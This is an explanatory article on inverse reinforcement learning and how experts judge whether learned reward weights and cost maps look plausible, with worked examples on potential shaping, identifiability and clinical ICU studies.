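# Expert face-validity review of learned reward weights and cost maps

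## Learned rewards, cost maps and what face validity means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. A researcher collects records of what a clinician, driver or robot operator did, assumes the person was pursuing a goal with reasonable skill, and computes what that goal most likely was. The result is a reward function, which gives every situation a number, high for situations the person seemed to seek and low for those the person seemed to avoid. It usually appears as a list of weights, one for each measured quantity. For a robot that has to move around, it usually appears as a cost map, which gives each patch of ground a penalty for crossing it.

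The correct reward for human behaviour is unknown, so researchers often show the learned weights or cost map to an expert in the field and ask whether they look sensible. The expert's judgement is called face validity, and asking for it is called a plausibility review. Experts can find a wrong reward sensible or a correct one odd, so the value of a review depends on how often their verdicts are right.

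### From records to weights

Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, explain ordinary reinforcement learning using the example of a clinician and a patient. The state is the patient's condition, including age, laboratory results and vital signs, and an action is a treatment. The transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given treatment, represents the patient's biology. The reward is a number that goes up when the patient improves and down when the patient gets worse or stays the same. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

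In IRL, the researcher has a sample of the policy but not the reward. The sample consists of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, such as one patient's chart over three days in intensive care.

When clinicians are asked to state their goals, they leave out the ones that seem obvious to them, and a machine that optimises the incomplete list may do harm. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, give an example from the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure. An intensivist might explain that she gives a vasopressor to raise blood pressure, but not mention that she also keeps the dose low because too much of the drug can itself cause shock.

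Inferring a person's goals from their actions requires an assumption about how the two relate, which Skalse and Abate (2023) call the behavioural model in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such models, all of which essentially assume that the person acts optimally with some noise. Real people fit that description only roughly. Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future or how the environment responds to actions.

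The commonly used reward is linear:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, which are measured quantities such as blood pressure or distance to an obstacle, and w holds one weight for each feature. A positive weight means more of the feature is better. This form has a weakness in medicine, where the goal is often a middle range, because a single weight on body temperature can only make hotter always better or always worse. A researcher who wants to reward a middle range has to build it into the features, for instance by adding a feature that equals 1 when the temperature is between 36 and 38 degrees and 0 otherwise.

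Fitting w takes some care. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, point out that for an older family of methods, max-margin apprenticeship learning, setting every weight to zero counts as a solution: if nothing earns any reward, every policy is optimal, the recorded one included. The maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, removes that problem. In its basic form, for settings where actions have predictable results, it gives each possible sequence τ a probability that grows with its total reward:

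P(τ) ∝ exp(w · Φ(τ))

where Φ(τ) adds up the features along the sequence. The fitting procedure then picks the weights that make the recorded sequences most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w turns out to be a plain difference: the average features in the demonstrations minus the average features that the model predicts. When the two averages match, the slope is zero and the fit is done. The solution is unique only relative to the features that the researcher chose and the behavioural model that the researcher assumed.

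In an invented example, a small robot has to cross a park from a gate to a shed. A researcher makes a cost map by laying a grid over the park and giving each cell a cost, which is reward with its sign reversed. Gravel costs 1 per cell, and grass costs 1 plus an extra amount estimated from the data. The gravel path is 10 cells long and the short cut is 6 cells of grass. The operator took the path in 9 of 10 recorded runs, so the average run crossed 0.6 cells of grass. Suppose the fit starts with an extra cost of 0.8. The path then costs 10 and the short cut 10.8, so the model gives the short cut a probability of 31% and predicts an average of 1.86 cells of grass. This is more than the recorded 0.6, so the fit raises the extra cost. At about 1.03, the short cut costs 12.2, its probability falls to 10%, and the predicted average matches the recorded one.

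A reviewer sees only the cost map, which shows the park from above, with the gravel in a pale colour, the lawn somewhat darker and perhaps a dark ring around each tree. She decides whether a careful driver would avoid the dark cells.

Reviewers see learned weights as a table or a set of graphs. Chang and colleagues used 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, to infer clinicians' goals in treating low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors. They fitted a linear reward and an additive one, which sums a separate curve for each feature. Both score the patient's predicted next state, on the assumption that doctors choose treatments based on what they expect to happen next. The directions of the linear weights for eight features are shown below, beside the clinical expectation for each.

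| Feature | Linear reward | Clinical expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | rises slightly with pressure | best between 65 and 100 |
| Systolic blood pressure | falls as pressure rises | low pressure is bad |
| Lactate | rises with lactate | worse above 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (3 = deep coma, 15 = fully conscious) | falls as consciousness improves | higher is better |
| Oxygen in the blood (PO2) | rises with oxygen | harmful above 100, too low below 80 |
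| Heart rate | falls as the rate rises | slower is generally better, within limits |
| Potassium | rises with potassium | best between 2.5 and 5.1 |
| Hematocrit (share of red cells) | falls as the share rises | too low means anaemia |

Six of the eight rows contradict clinical expectations. Taken literally, the coma scale row means that the doctors preferred their patients to be unconscious. A reviewer can judge the signs and relative sizes of the weights, but their absolute sizes mean little because doubling every weight changes no decision.

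### Why matching the actions does not settle it

In a simulator, a researcher can write the reward, generate behaviour from it and check whether IRL recovers that reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did this on two standard toy problems, a gridworld and a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They then turned to hospital data, where this check is not possible.

A reward written by experts can look sensible and still produce a bad policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from sepsis treatment. Raghu and colleagues wrote a reward that penalised high organ-failure scores, but the resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues later explained that severely ill patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and still had bad scores. The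 records lacked similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm could not learn that withholding treatment was worse.

It is also unclear whether a true reward exists. Clinicians do not make decisions by consulting a weighted sum. If the behavioural model is only roughly right, the inferred reward is at best a good summary of a clinician's behaviour, and "the true reward" means the one that would have produced that behaviour if the model were correct.

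Researchers can always compute action matching, the share of recorded decisions that the policy derived from the learned reward reproduces. In the data of Chang and colleagues, the linear reward matched 74.8% of decisions and the additive reward 74.7%, but the additive reward largely agreed with clinical ranges, while the linear one had the reversals shown in the table. The two policies also differed, and the one from the linear reward gave only fluids, although the clinicians gave both fluids and vasopressors.

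A policy that never uses one of the two drugs can score as well as one that uses both, partly because action matching tests a policy only in the situations that the clinicians' decisions produced, not in those its own choices would bring about. The training procedure also raises the score. Chang and colleagues added a term that pulls the policy towards copying the recorded actions, and when they removed it, the additive model's match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. A model that only copies, with no reward, came within three points of the best result. Action matching can expose a reward whose policy looks nothing like the records, but it could not distinguish between these two rewards, and only reading them showed that one was strange.

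### A disputed term

The phrase "face validity" comes to IRL with two histories, and they give it somewhat different meanings.

The older meaning of face validity comes from psychological and educational testing, where it concerns whether a test looks as though it measures what it should. In 1947 Mosier called it a dangerous idea, "glib and comforting" to people without the time, means or skill to show validity in any other way. Newfields (2002), in *Challenging the notion of face validity*, reproduces the passage and objects that the value of surface appearance is cosmetic and that the judges are mostly novices. He also borrows a colleague's nickname, "faith validity", for the belief that a test is fine without evidence.

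Newfields was answering *Face Validity* (Roberts, 2000), which had defended face validity with a practical argument. People who take a test that looks irrelevant to them may not try hard, so their scores drop and the test measures their ability less well. Appearance can thus damage validity in the strict sense. This argument works well for examinations but not for learned rewards. The clinicians in a database treated their patients years before anyone graphed the weights, so the graph's appearance cannot affect the data.

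Others have defended the concept by trying to make it precise. Nevo (1985), in *Face Validity Revisited*, proposed a definition with four facets and presented data to show that face validity can be measured reliably. Researchers who build questionnaires now measure it routinely. For *Development and validation of an assessment tool for public health emergency management* (2025), the researchers invited 30 specialists to rate each item on a four-point scale and kept the items that reached an index of 0.80. Such an index measures how far the raters agree that an item is clear and relevant, but raters can agree and still be wrong, so Mosier's complaint still stands on that point.

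Face validity has a second history in simulation modelling, which is closer to the review of learned rewards. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines it as a technique in which people who know the system judge whether the model or its behaviour is reasonable, for example whether the outputs respond to the inputs as they should. These judges are experts, so Newfields's complaint about novices does not apply. Sargent lists many other techniques, such as comparison with historical data, and notes that modellers generally combine several. Öztürk, in *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects*, classes face validation as an informal method and observes that modellers favour it when data are limited. Data on human rewards are always limited, because however many treatment records there are, none contains an observation of the reward itself. Validation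 may therefore depend on expert review much more than Sargent intends.

Whether a plausibility review counts as evidence of "validity" depends partly on how the word is defined. Like any other test, the review has error rates, and it is more useful to know how large they are.

### Hits and false alarms

A learned reward is right or wrong, and a reviewer passes it or flags it.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
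|---|---|---|
| Reward is wrong | hit | miss |
| Reward is right | false alarm | correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of wrong rewards that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct rewards they flag. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Rewards with different weights can rank all policies in the same order, so any reward that gives the same ranking as a correct reward should also count as correct.

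Suppose that 30 of 100 learned rewards are wrong. A reviewer who flags 60% of the wrong rewards and 20% of the right ones passes 12 wrong and 56 right, so about 18% of the rewards she approves are wrong, down from 30%. A second reviewer flags 20% of the rewards whether they are right or wrong. He passes 24 wrong and 56 right, so 30% of the rewards he approves are wrong, the same as before his review. In a paper, both approvals would appear as "our clinical collaborator found the weights plausible". Telling the reviewers apart requires testing them on rewards already known to be right or wrong, which in practice means using a simulator or planting faults on purpose.

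### Who does the reviewing

Papers tend to report that a reward "agrees with clinical knowledge" without clearly stating whose knowledge it was. It can come from an independent expert, a published guideline used in place of an expert, or the authors.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had a clinical expert review the learned reward. He sorted its features into those that made sense, including some he might not have remembered to list himself, and those that were perhaps artefacts. A person can do this because he can notice things nobody asked him about. But he was only one clinician, and the paper calls him "our clinical expert", which suggests that he worked alongside the project and was only partly independent.

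Chang and colleagues relied mainly on documents. They marked the normal range from clinical guidelines as a green band on each graph and checked whether the reward was high inside it. For blood pressure and lactate, they also compared their curves with a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. Guidelines are impartial and the same for every reader. However, they describe what care should achieve, while IRL infers what clinicians actually pursued, and low blood pressure has no standard treatment strategy. A reward that departs from the guideline may accurately reflect doctors who departed from it, in which case flagging the reward would be a false alarm.

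The authors still had to interpret the graphs, so they were reviewers too. Their additive reward stayed high at a systolic pressure of around 200 and was also high at oxygen levels too low to justify it. They attributed both problems to artefacts of the method and kept the model. When the linear reward contradicted clinical sense, they counted it as evidence against the linear reward. This difference in treatment can be fairly defended, since the linear reward had whole trends backwards and the additive one mostly went wrong at extreme values. Still, they knew which model was theirs and had no blinding or similar safeguard when they judged it. Sargent notes that development teams frequently decide for themselves whether their simulation model is valid, and that it is usually better to leave the decision to the model's users or an independent third party.

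## Why correct weights can look wrong and wrong weights can look right

Even an experienced, independent reviewer can misjudge a learned reward, because how a reward looks is a poor guide to the decisions it leads to. Some changes make a reward look absurd without altering the best policy, while other changes are hard to see but alter it completely. Several sets of weights may also fit the records equally well, though only some of them look sensible.

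### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best, because every policy's total grows by the same factor. Scale does affect predicted behaviour when the behavioural model includes noise. In the park example, doubling all the costs widens the cost gap between the gravel path and the short cut from about 2.2 to 4.4. The maximum-entropy model then predicts that the operator takes the short cut about 1% of the time instead of 10%. A large weight can therefore reflect a strong preference or just an operator who behaves consistently.

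Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank in a continuing task, one that never ends. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so a bonus of c per step adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every policy's total. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) states an equivalent result in a lemma, that adding (1 − γ)c to each reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves the differences in value between states unchanged.

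Adding a constant to every cell's cost can change the predicted path when the run ends at a goal. If the researcher adds 1 to the cost of every cell in the park, the 10-cell path costs 20 and the 6-cell short cut costs 18.2. The short cut now has the lower total cost, and the model predicts it in 86% of runs. Plotting software often colours a map from its own lowest value to its own highest. The original and altered cost maps then look identical, so a reviewer would approve both or reject both.

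Potential shaping is a less obvious change. The researcher picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each move the agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof takes a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and adds up the discounted extra terms:

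[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. In an endless task with a bounded potential, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

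In a task that ends, the last potential stays in the total reward. The appendix to *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, proves that in this case any two sequences with the same start and the same end gain the same constant. Sequences that end in different places may not, so the potential has to be zero at every end state. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), that is the only requirement for tasks of finite length. The requirement also explains the trouble with constants in the park, because adding a constant amounts to shaping with the same potential everywhere, including at the goal, where it has to be zero.

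### An absurd reward and a sensible one

A corridor has four states, numbered 0 to 3. A robot starts at state 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The run ends when it enters state 3, which earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to state 3 gives a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

Suppose a researcher adds a potential of 10 at state 1 and 0 everywhere else. Entering state 1 now pays 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it for state 2 costs 10. The return from state 0 is

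9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

which is the same as before. The robot cannot profit by pacing between states 0 and 1 either, since the charge of 10 comes one step after each payment of 9 and is worth exactly 9 by then. The rule about end states matters here too. A potential of −2 at state 3 would turn the payment for arriving into 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the robot would do best never to arrive.

A reviewer would call the shaped reward absurd because it gives a huge bonus for reaching an unimportant spot and a bigger penalty for leaving it towards the goal. Both are much larger than the reward for finishing. She would probably prefer a reward that adds half a point for every step to the right.

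| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Half a point per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 (end) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best policy | go straight to the end | go straight to the end | shuttle between 1 and 2 for ever |

Under the half-point reward, going straight to the end returns 2.17, but walking to state 2 and then shuttling between states 1 and 2 forever returns 2.87, because the robot earns the bonus again on each trip and loses nothing by stepping back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known "bugs" in reward design to added terms that do not come from a potential, and proves that any such term can change which policy is best in some environment. Action matching would show that the half-point reward is wrong if the recorded robot had walked straight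 to the end. Someone who only read the numbers would approve the half-point reward and reject the shaped one.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that any continuous potential, even a well-chosen one, gives some shaping rewards the wrong sign. With γ = 0.9, for example, moving from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 5.3 is progress, but the shaping term is 0.9 × 5.3 − 5 = −0.23, a small punishment.

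Shaping can flip the sign of a clinical weight as well. Suppose the true reward is just the patient's blood pressure after treatment, m′, and the potential is −2m, where m is the pressure before treatment. Leaving aside what happens when the hospital stay ends, the shaped reward is

m′ − 1.8m′ + 2m = 2m − 0.8m′

The weight on the pressure after treatment is now negative, so the doctor appears to want the pressure to fall, but the best treatment for every patient is still the one that raises it.

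### What the demonstrations leave open

IRL cannot choose between rewards that produce the same behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what remains undetermined. For the common noisy models of behaviour, demonstrations cannot rule out any potential shaping, or any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. They also don't constrain the reward for moves that nobody could have reached. A dark patch behind a locked gate on a cost map may therefore not reflect anything in the demonstrations.

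If the model assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, even more reward functions fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, under this assumption, no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

Comparing several people's behavior can narrow the set of rewards that could explain it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which a reward can be determined, up to a constant, from two people who share it but discount the future differently or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the general condition into one that researchers can check from the transition probabilities.

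Rolland and colleagues proved that if a reward can take any form, it cannot be identified from the behavior of any number of experts when the state includes a variable that no one's actions affect, such as the weather. A hospital patient's age is such a variable. No treatment changes it, so a reward for age alone doesn't change which treatments are chosen, at least while treatment does not affect how long the record runs. The average age in the model's predictions always equals the average in the records, so the fitting procedure leaves the weight on age at its starting value. A reviewer who objects to a positive weight on age would therefore be objecting to an arbitrary starting value.

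Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes much of the freedom, because few shaping terms are weighted sums of the listed features. The blood pressure example needed the pressure both before and after treatment. If the list includes only the pressure after treatment, the fit cannot produce the flipped reward. Rolland and colleagues' result for linear rewards also requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Real measurements often nearly violate this requirement.

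### Correlated features and flipped signs

Suppose x₁ is the number of a patient's failing organs and x₂ is a severity score that gives two points for each, so that x₂ = 2x₁ in all the data. Weights of (−1, 0) give a reward of −x₁, and weights of (1, −1) give x₁ − 2x₁, which is also −x₁. Because the rewards are identical for every patient in the records, no test on those records can tell the two sets of weights apart. But a reviewer who reads (1, −1) one weight at a time will conclude from the positive weight on x₁ that the doctors wanted organs to fail.

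Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = −1 fits the data equally well, so the choice among them must rest on something else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes IRL algorithms as different principles for selecting one answer from a set of equivalent ones. Many researchers add a penalty that keeps weights small. In this example, a slight penalty on the squares of the weights yields (−0.2, −0.4), and a slight penalty on their absolute values yields (0, −0.5). Both pairs look sensible, but their signs come from the penalty rather than the data.

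The reviewer's knowledge is useful here because the rewards differ for a patient who breaks the pattern. For someone with three failing organs and a severity score of 2, weights of (−1, 0) give −3 and weights of (1, −1) give +1. The reviewer has good reason to prefer the first pair, but that reason comes from medicine, so her approval does not show that the records supported it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (Bondade, 2026) fitted a reward to the keystroke timing of 85 people, 42 of whom had Parkinson's. The first version of the reward had four features, including effort and smoothness. These two had a correlation of 1.000 in typical contexts, and the fit divided the weight between them almost arbitrarily. For 17.6% of the subjects, the weight on speed had the opposite sign from the one expected.

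Bondade merged the two features into one and reported that the signs were now stable, but the figures do not clearly support this. After the merger, 77% of subjects had a negative speed weight, so 23% lacked the expected sign, more than before. The merged feature also still had a correlation of 0.946 with speed.

It is unclear which sign Bondade should have expected for the speed weight. The speed feature is the negative of the gap between keystrokes, so a negative weight rewards slow typing. Bondade uses this reading to explain why patients with more severe symptoms have more negative weights. Elsewhere, the paper takes the large share of negative weights as agreeing with the idea that most people prefer to type fast. Each reading sounds plausible where it appears, which shows how easily a reader can find an explanation for a sign.

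The sign of the correlation between the speed weight and the severity of patients' motor symptoms also depended on how Bondade represented the possible actions. The correlation was −0.607 with gaps sorted into five bins and +0.414 with fixed percentile points. The study is a single-author preprint, and its clinical claims need independent confirmation.

### A straight line through a middle range

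When the real goal is a middle range, the sign of a linear weight depends on which patients are in the data.

Suppose doctors want a mean arterial pressure of 80, and the true reward for a pressure of m is −(m − 80)²/100. Three patients with pressures of 50, 60 and 70 have rewards of −9, −4 and −1, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.4 per unit of pressure. For patients at 90, 100 and 110, the rewards are −1, −4 and −9, and the line falls by 0.4 per unit. If patients are spread evenly around 80, the line is flat. For any symmetrical spread around an average of μ, the slope is −2(μ − 80)/100, so it depends only on how far the average pressure is above or below the target.

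IRL fits choices rather than reward values, but the effect is similar. Doctors whose patients mostly have low blood pressure choose treatments that raise it, so the learned weight on blood pressure is positive. The same doctors would produce a negative weight on a ward full of patients with high blood pressure. If the data combine both wards, the weight may be near zero, which a reviewer could read as indifference to blood pressure.

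A reviewer who knows only that very low pressure is dangerous will approve the positive weight and reject the negative one, although both summarize the same goal equally poorly. This may explain some of the reversed signs in the linear reward that Chang and colleagues fitted to intensive-care records. The positive weight is also dangerous, because a policy that follows it will keep raising the pressure past 80.

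### When the record leaves something out

Doctors can base decisions on things they see at the bedside that never reach the database. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two treatments. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data doesn't include blood pressure.

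In the data given to an IRL algorithm, the patients look identical, but a quarter received A and three quarters received B. The algorithm therefore assigns B the higher reward and treats each choice of A as a mistake. A maximum-entropy model of this single choice would put B's reward ahead by log 3, or about 1.1. A clinician who thinks of B as the standard treatment may find that plausible, but a policy that follows the reward will give B to every patient with low blood pressure.

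Careless doctors and a missing measurement could explain the records equally well. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are close to optimal and ask how much unrecorded information would be needed to make their actions look that way. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded observations. It then freezes that reward and gives each patient's stay its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and another term discourages improving the predictions in any other way. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

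Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of brain tumour treatment and 1,684 intensive-care stays from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. In the navigation tasks, the expert knew whether to turn left or right at certain points and the algorithm did not. In the other two settings, the researchers hid some of the recorded features to see whether the measure would grow.

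| Task | What the algorithm could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden turn | position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour simulator | all but one weak feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
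| Tumour simulator | time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour simulator | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For navigation, the percentages cover only the regions where the expert had to turn. Ordinary IRL matched the expert nearly everywhere else. The size of the adjustments changes as expected. When one hidden fact determines two linked turns, the adjustment is about as large as for a single turn. When the two turns are independent and depend on two hidden facts, it more than doubles. In intensive care, adding variables with little bearing on treatment barely changes the adjustment, while adding the full record cuts it by more than half.

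The jump from 63% to 89% in intensive care is less impressive than it looks. The algorithm fits each stay's adjustments to the same decisions it then scores. With 30 regions and four possible treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers for an average of about 60 decisions, although the penalty pushes many of those numbers towards zero. The method also assumes that doctors are nearly optimal, so their real mistakes and differences of habit would show up as missing information.

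For a plausibility review, the method's main limitation is that it does not repair the reward. The second phase freezes the reward, and Benac and colleagues state that they do not recover the missing information. The reviewer would see the same reward as before, along with a number indicating how far to trust it. That could still help her when a weight looks strange, since a large number suggests that the doctors may have been responding to something outside the record.

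### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Potential shaping can make a correct reward unreadable, so it should also be possible to use shaping to make it readable again. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed converting a learned reward into the simplest equivalent one before anyone looks at it. A researcher chooses which rewards count as equivalent and a cost J that measures how hard a reward is to read. A search then finds the equivalent reward with the lowest cost:

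r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r

Jenner and Gleave treated rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. To find an equivalent reward that is easier to read, they adjust a potential, stored as a table or a small neural network, until a measure of how hard the reward is to read stops falling. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it works for any kind of model. They tried two types of measure. One favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most moves, and the other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. Because neither covers everything that makes a reward readable, they suggest showing the user several versions.

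In the corridor, the absolute values of the shaped reward over the five possible moves add up to 39, compared with 1 for the original. A search for the sparsest version, the one with the smallest sum, would therefore remove the absurd rewards at state 1. On a corridor this short, though, it would go past the original to a version with a sum of 0.361, which gives zero reward for every step to the right, including the last, and −0.17 or −0.19 for a step to the left. That version is equivalent and easy to read, but it gives no reward for reaching the goal, and a reviewer looking for one might flag it.

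Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards they had written for a 10 × 10 grid. One gave a reward of 1 for reaching a corner, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both with shaping terms, some based on the distance to the goal and some random. The method recovered something close to the original in each case.

They also learned rewards for the same grids in two ways. Adversarial IRL trains a reward to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a policy's, while training the policy to imitate the expert. The other method learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The experts and the comparisons were all simulated. After simplification, the rewards learned from comparisons were still very noisy, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. The rewards from adversarial IRL differed even more from the true reward, and simplification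 did not make them readable.

Results were better for the hill-climbing car. The method made rewards learned from comparisons clearly simpler, though they were still noisy. For hand-written rewards with simple shaping, it recovered the original except for a constant.

According to Jenner and Gleave, the noise that remains after simplification probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. If a learned reward differed from the true one only by shaping, further shaping could remove the difference. A reviewer who flags a reward that stays unreadable after simplification is therefore more likely to be right than wrong. This inference works only when the true reward is known to be simple, as it was in these grids, and a clinician's goals may not be simple in any form.

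Jenner and Gleave claim that simplified rewards are easier to understand, but they judged this themselves from the plots and did not ask other people to compare the rewards before and after simplification. They also mention that a wider definition of equivalence might remove more of the noise, though the simplified reward might then recommend different actions in an environment that behaves differently.

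Two surveys from 2025 still cite this method for making learned rewards readable. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as a way to evaluate a reward through an equivalent form, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists it with methods that learn tree-shaped or sparse rewards from the start.

More recent work uses similar mathematics, mainly to select a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation rule that selects one member of each set of equivalent rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for every reward consistent with a given policy, then chooses among them by assuming that the true reward is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. With either method, two laboratories with equivalent rewards would show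 reviewers the same picture. But a unique reward is not necessarily readable, and assuming sparsity may produce a tidy but wrong reward if the true one is not sparse.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a learned reward without changing it, by showing alternative sequences of behaviour that the reader can compare with the original. The reader doesn't have to interpret individual reward values, which potential shaping can change almost arbitrarily. Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every complete sequence with the same start and end, so the difference between the totals is the same for every shaped version of the reward.

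## Clinicians reading rewards inferred from treatment records

Medical studies that use IRL rarely report showing the learned reward to a clinician who is not an author. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the most detailed account of such a review. Their clinical expert, a practising intensivist, accepted most of their reward for treating low blood pressure, made allowances for some of it and objected to one part.

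### One intensivist and one reward

The records, divided into half-hour steps, covered 16,502 adult patients in the MIMIC-III database. At each step the clinicians gave one of five dose levels of vasopressors and one of five dose levels of fluids, for 25 possible actions.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensivists and found that they tend to think about a patient's condition in discrete terms, judging a blood pressure, for example, as acceptable or concerning. The researchers built the reward the same way, splitting each feature into low, medium and high ranges and giving every combination of ranges its own weight. The fitting procedure set the boundaries between ranges. Three ranges for each of the 18 available measurements would have produced about 387 million combinations, so they consulted clinicians and kept five features, which gave 3⁵ = 243 combinations: mean blood pressure,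 heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen). A penalty on large weights pushed most of the 243 weights towards zero, leaving only about 73 that were noticeable.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also trained an opaque version, in which an ordinary neural network computed the reward. Both versions started from a policy that copied the clinicians. On the fifth of patients held out for testing, the copying policy matched 73.69% of the clinicians' decisions, the opaque model 71.08% and the readable model 64.43%. Learning a reward therefore reduced agreement with the clinicians, and making the reward readable reduced it by nearly seven more points. Most of the serious mismatches were at high doses, probably in decisions about the sickest patients. The researchers suspect that five features, each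 divided into three ranges, cannot capture what clinicians consider in extreme cases.

The intensivist never saw the opaque reward because the researchers had no clear way to summarise it. They had tried to approximate it with a decision tree of 243 leaves, but the tree's typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Although the opaque reward better reproduced the clinicians' decisions, it is unknown whether the intensivist would have preferred it.

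He compared the readable reward's learned ranges with the values at which he would step up treatment, then considered which combinations earned high and low rewards.

| Part of the reward | The intensivist's reaction | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Upper range for blood pressure | made sense | none needed |
| Lower limit for blood pressure, around 47 | lower than he expected, but possibly reasonable | a doctor might act at 55 in order to avoid 47 |
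| Lower range for urine output | matched his own cut-offs | none needed |
| Ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine | differed from his own | the drugs mainly target blood pressure and urine, so other signals may be weaker |
| Higher reward for higher pressure and more urine | confirmed as the goal of treatment | none needed |
| Trends for heart rate, lactate and creatinine | consistent with better health | doctors may protect these without aiming at them |
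| Creatinine sometimes outweighs blood pressure | ran counter to his intuition | the reward only approximates what clinicians do |

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report no change to the model after any of these reactions. They describe improving the method with this kind of expert input as future work.

The allowance for the limit of 47 is sensible, since a reward describes conditions to avoid and doctors usually act before a patient reaches them. But the same reasoning would have justified a limit of 42 or 52 equally well. The intensivist had not said beforehand which values he would consider wrong, so it is hard to tell which limits he would have rejected.

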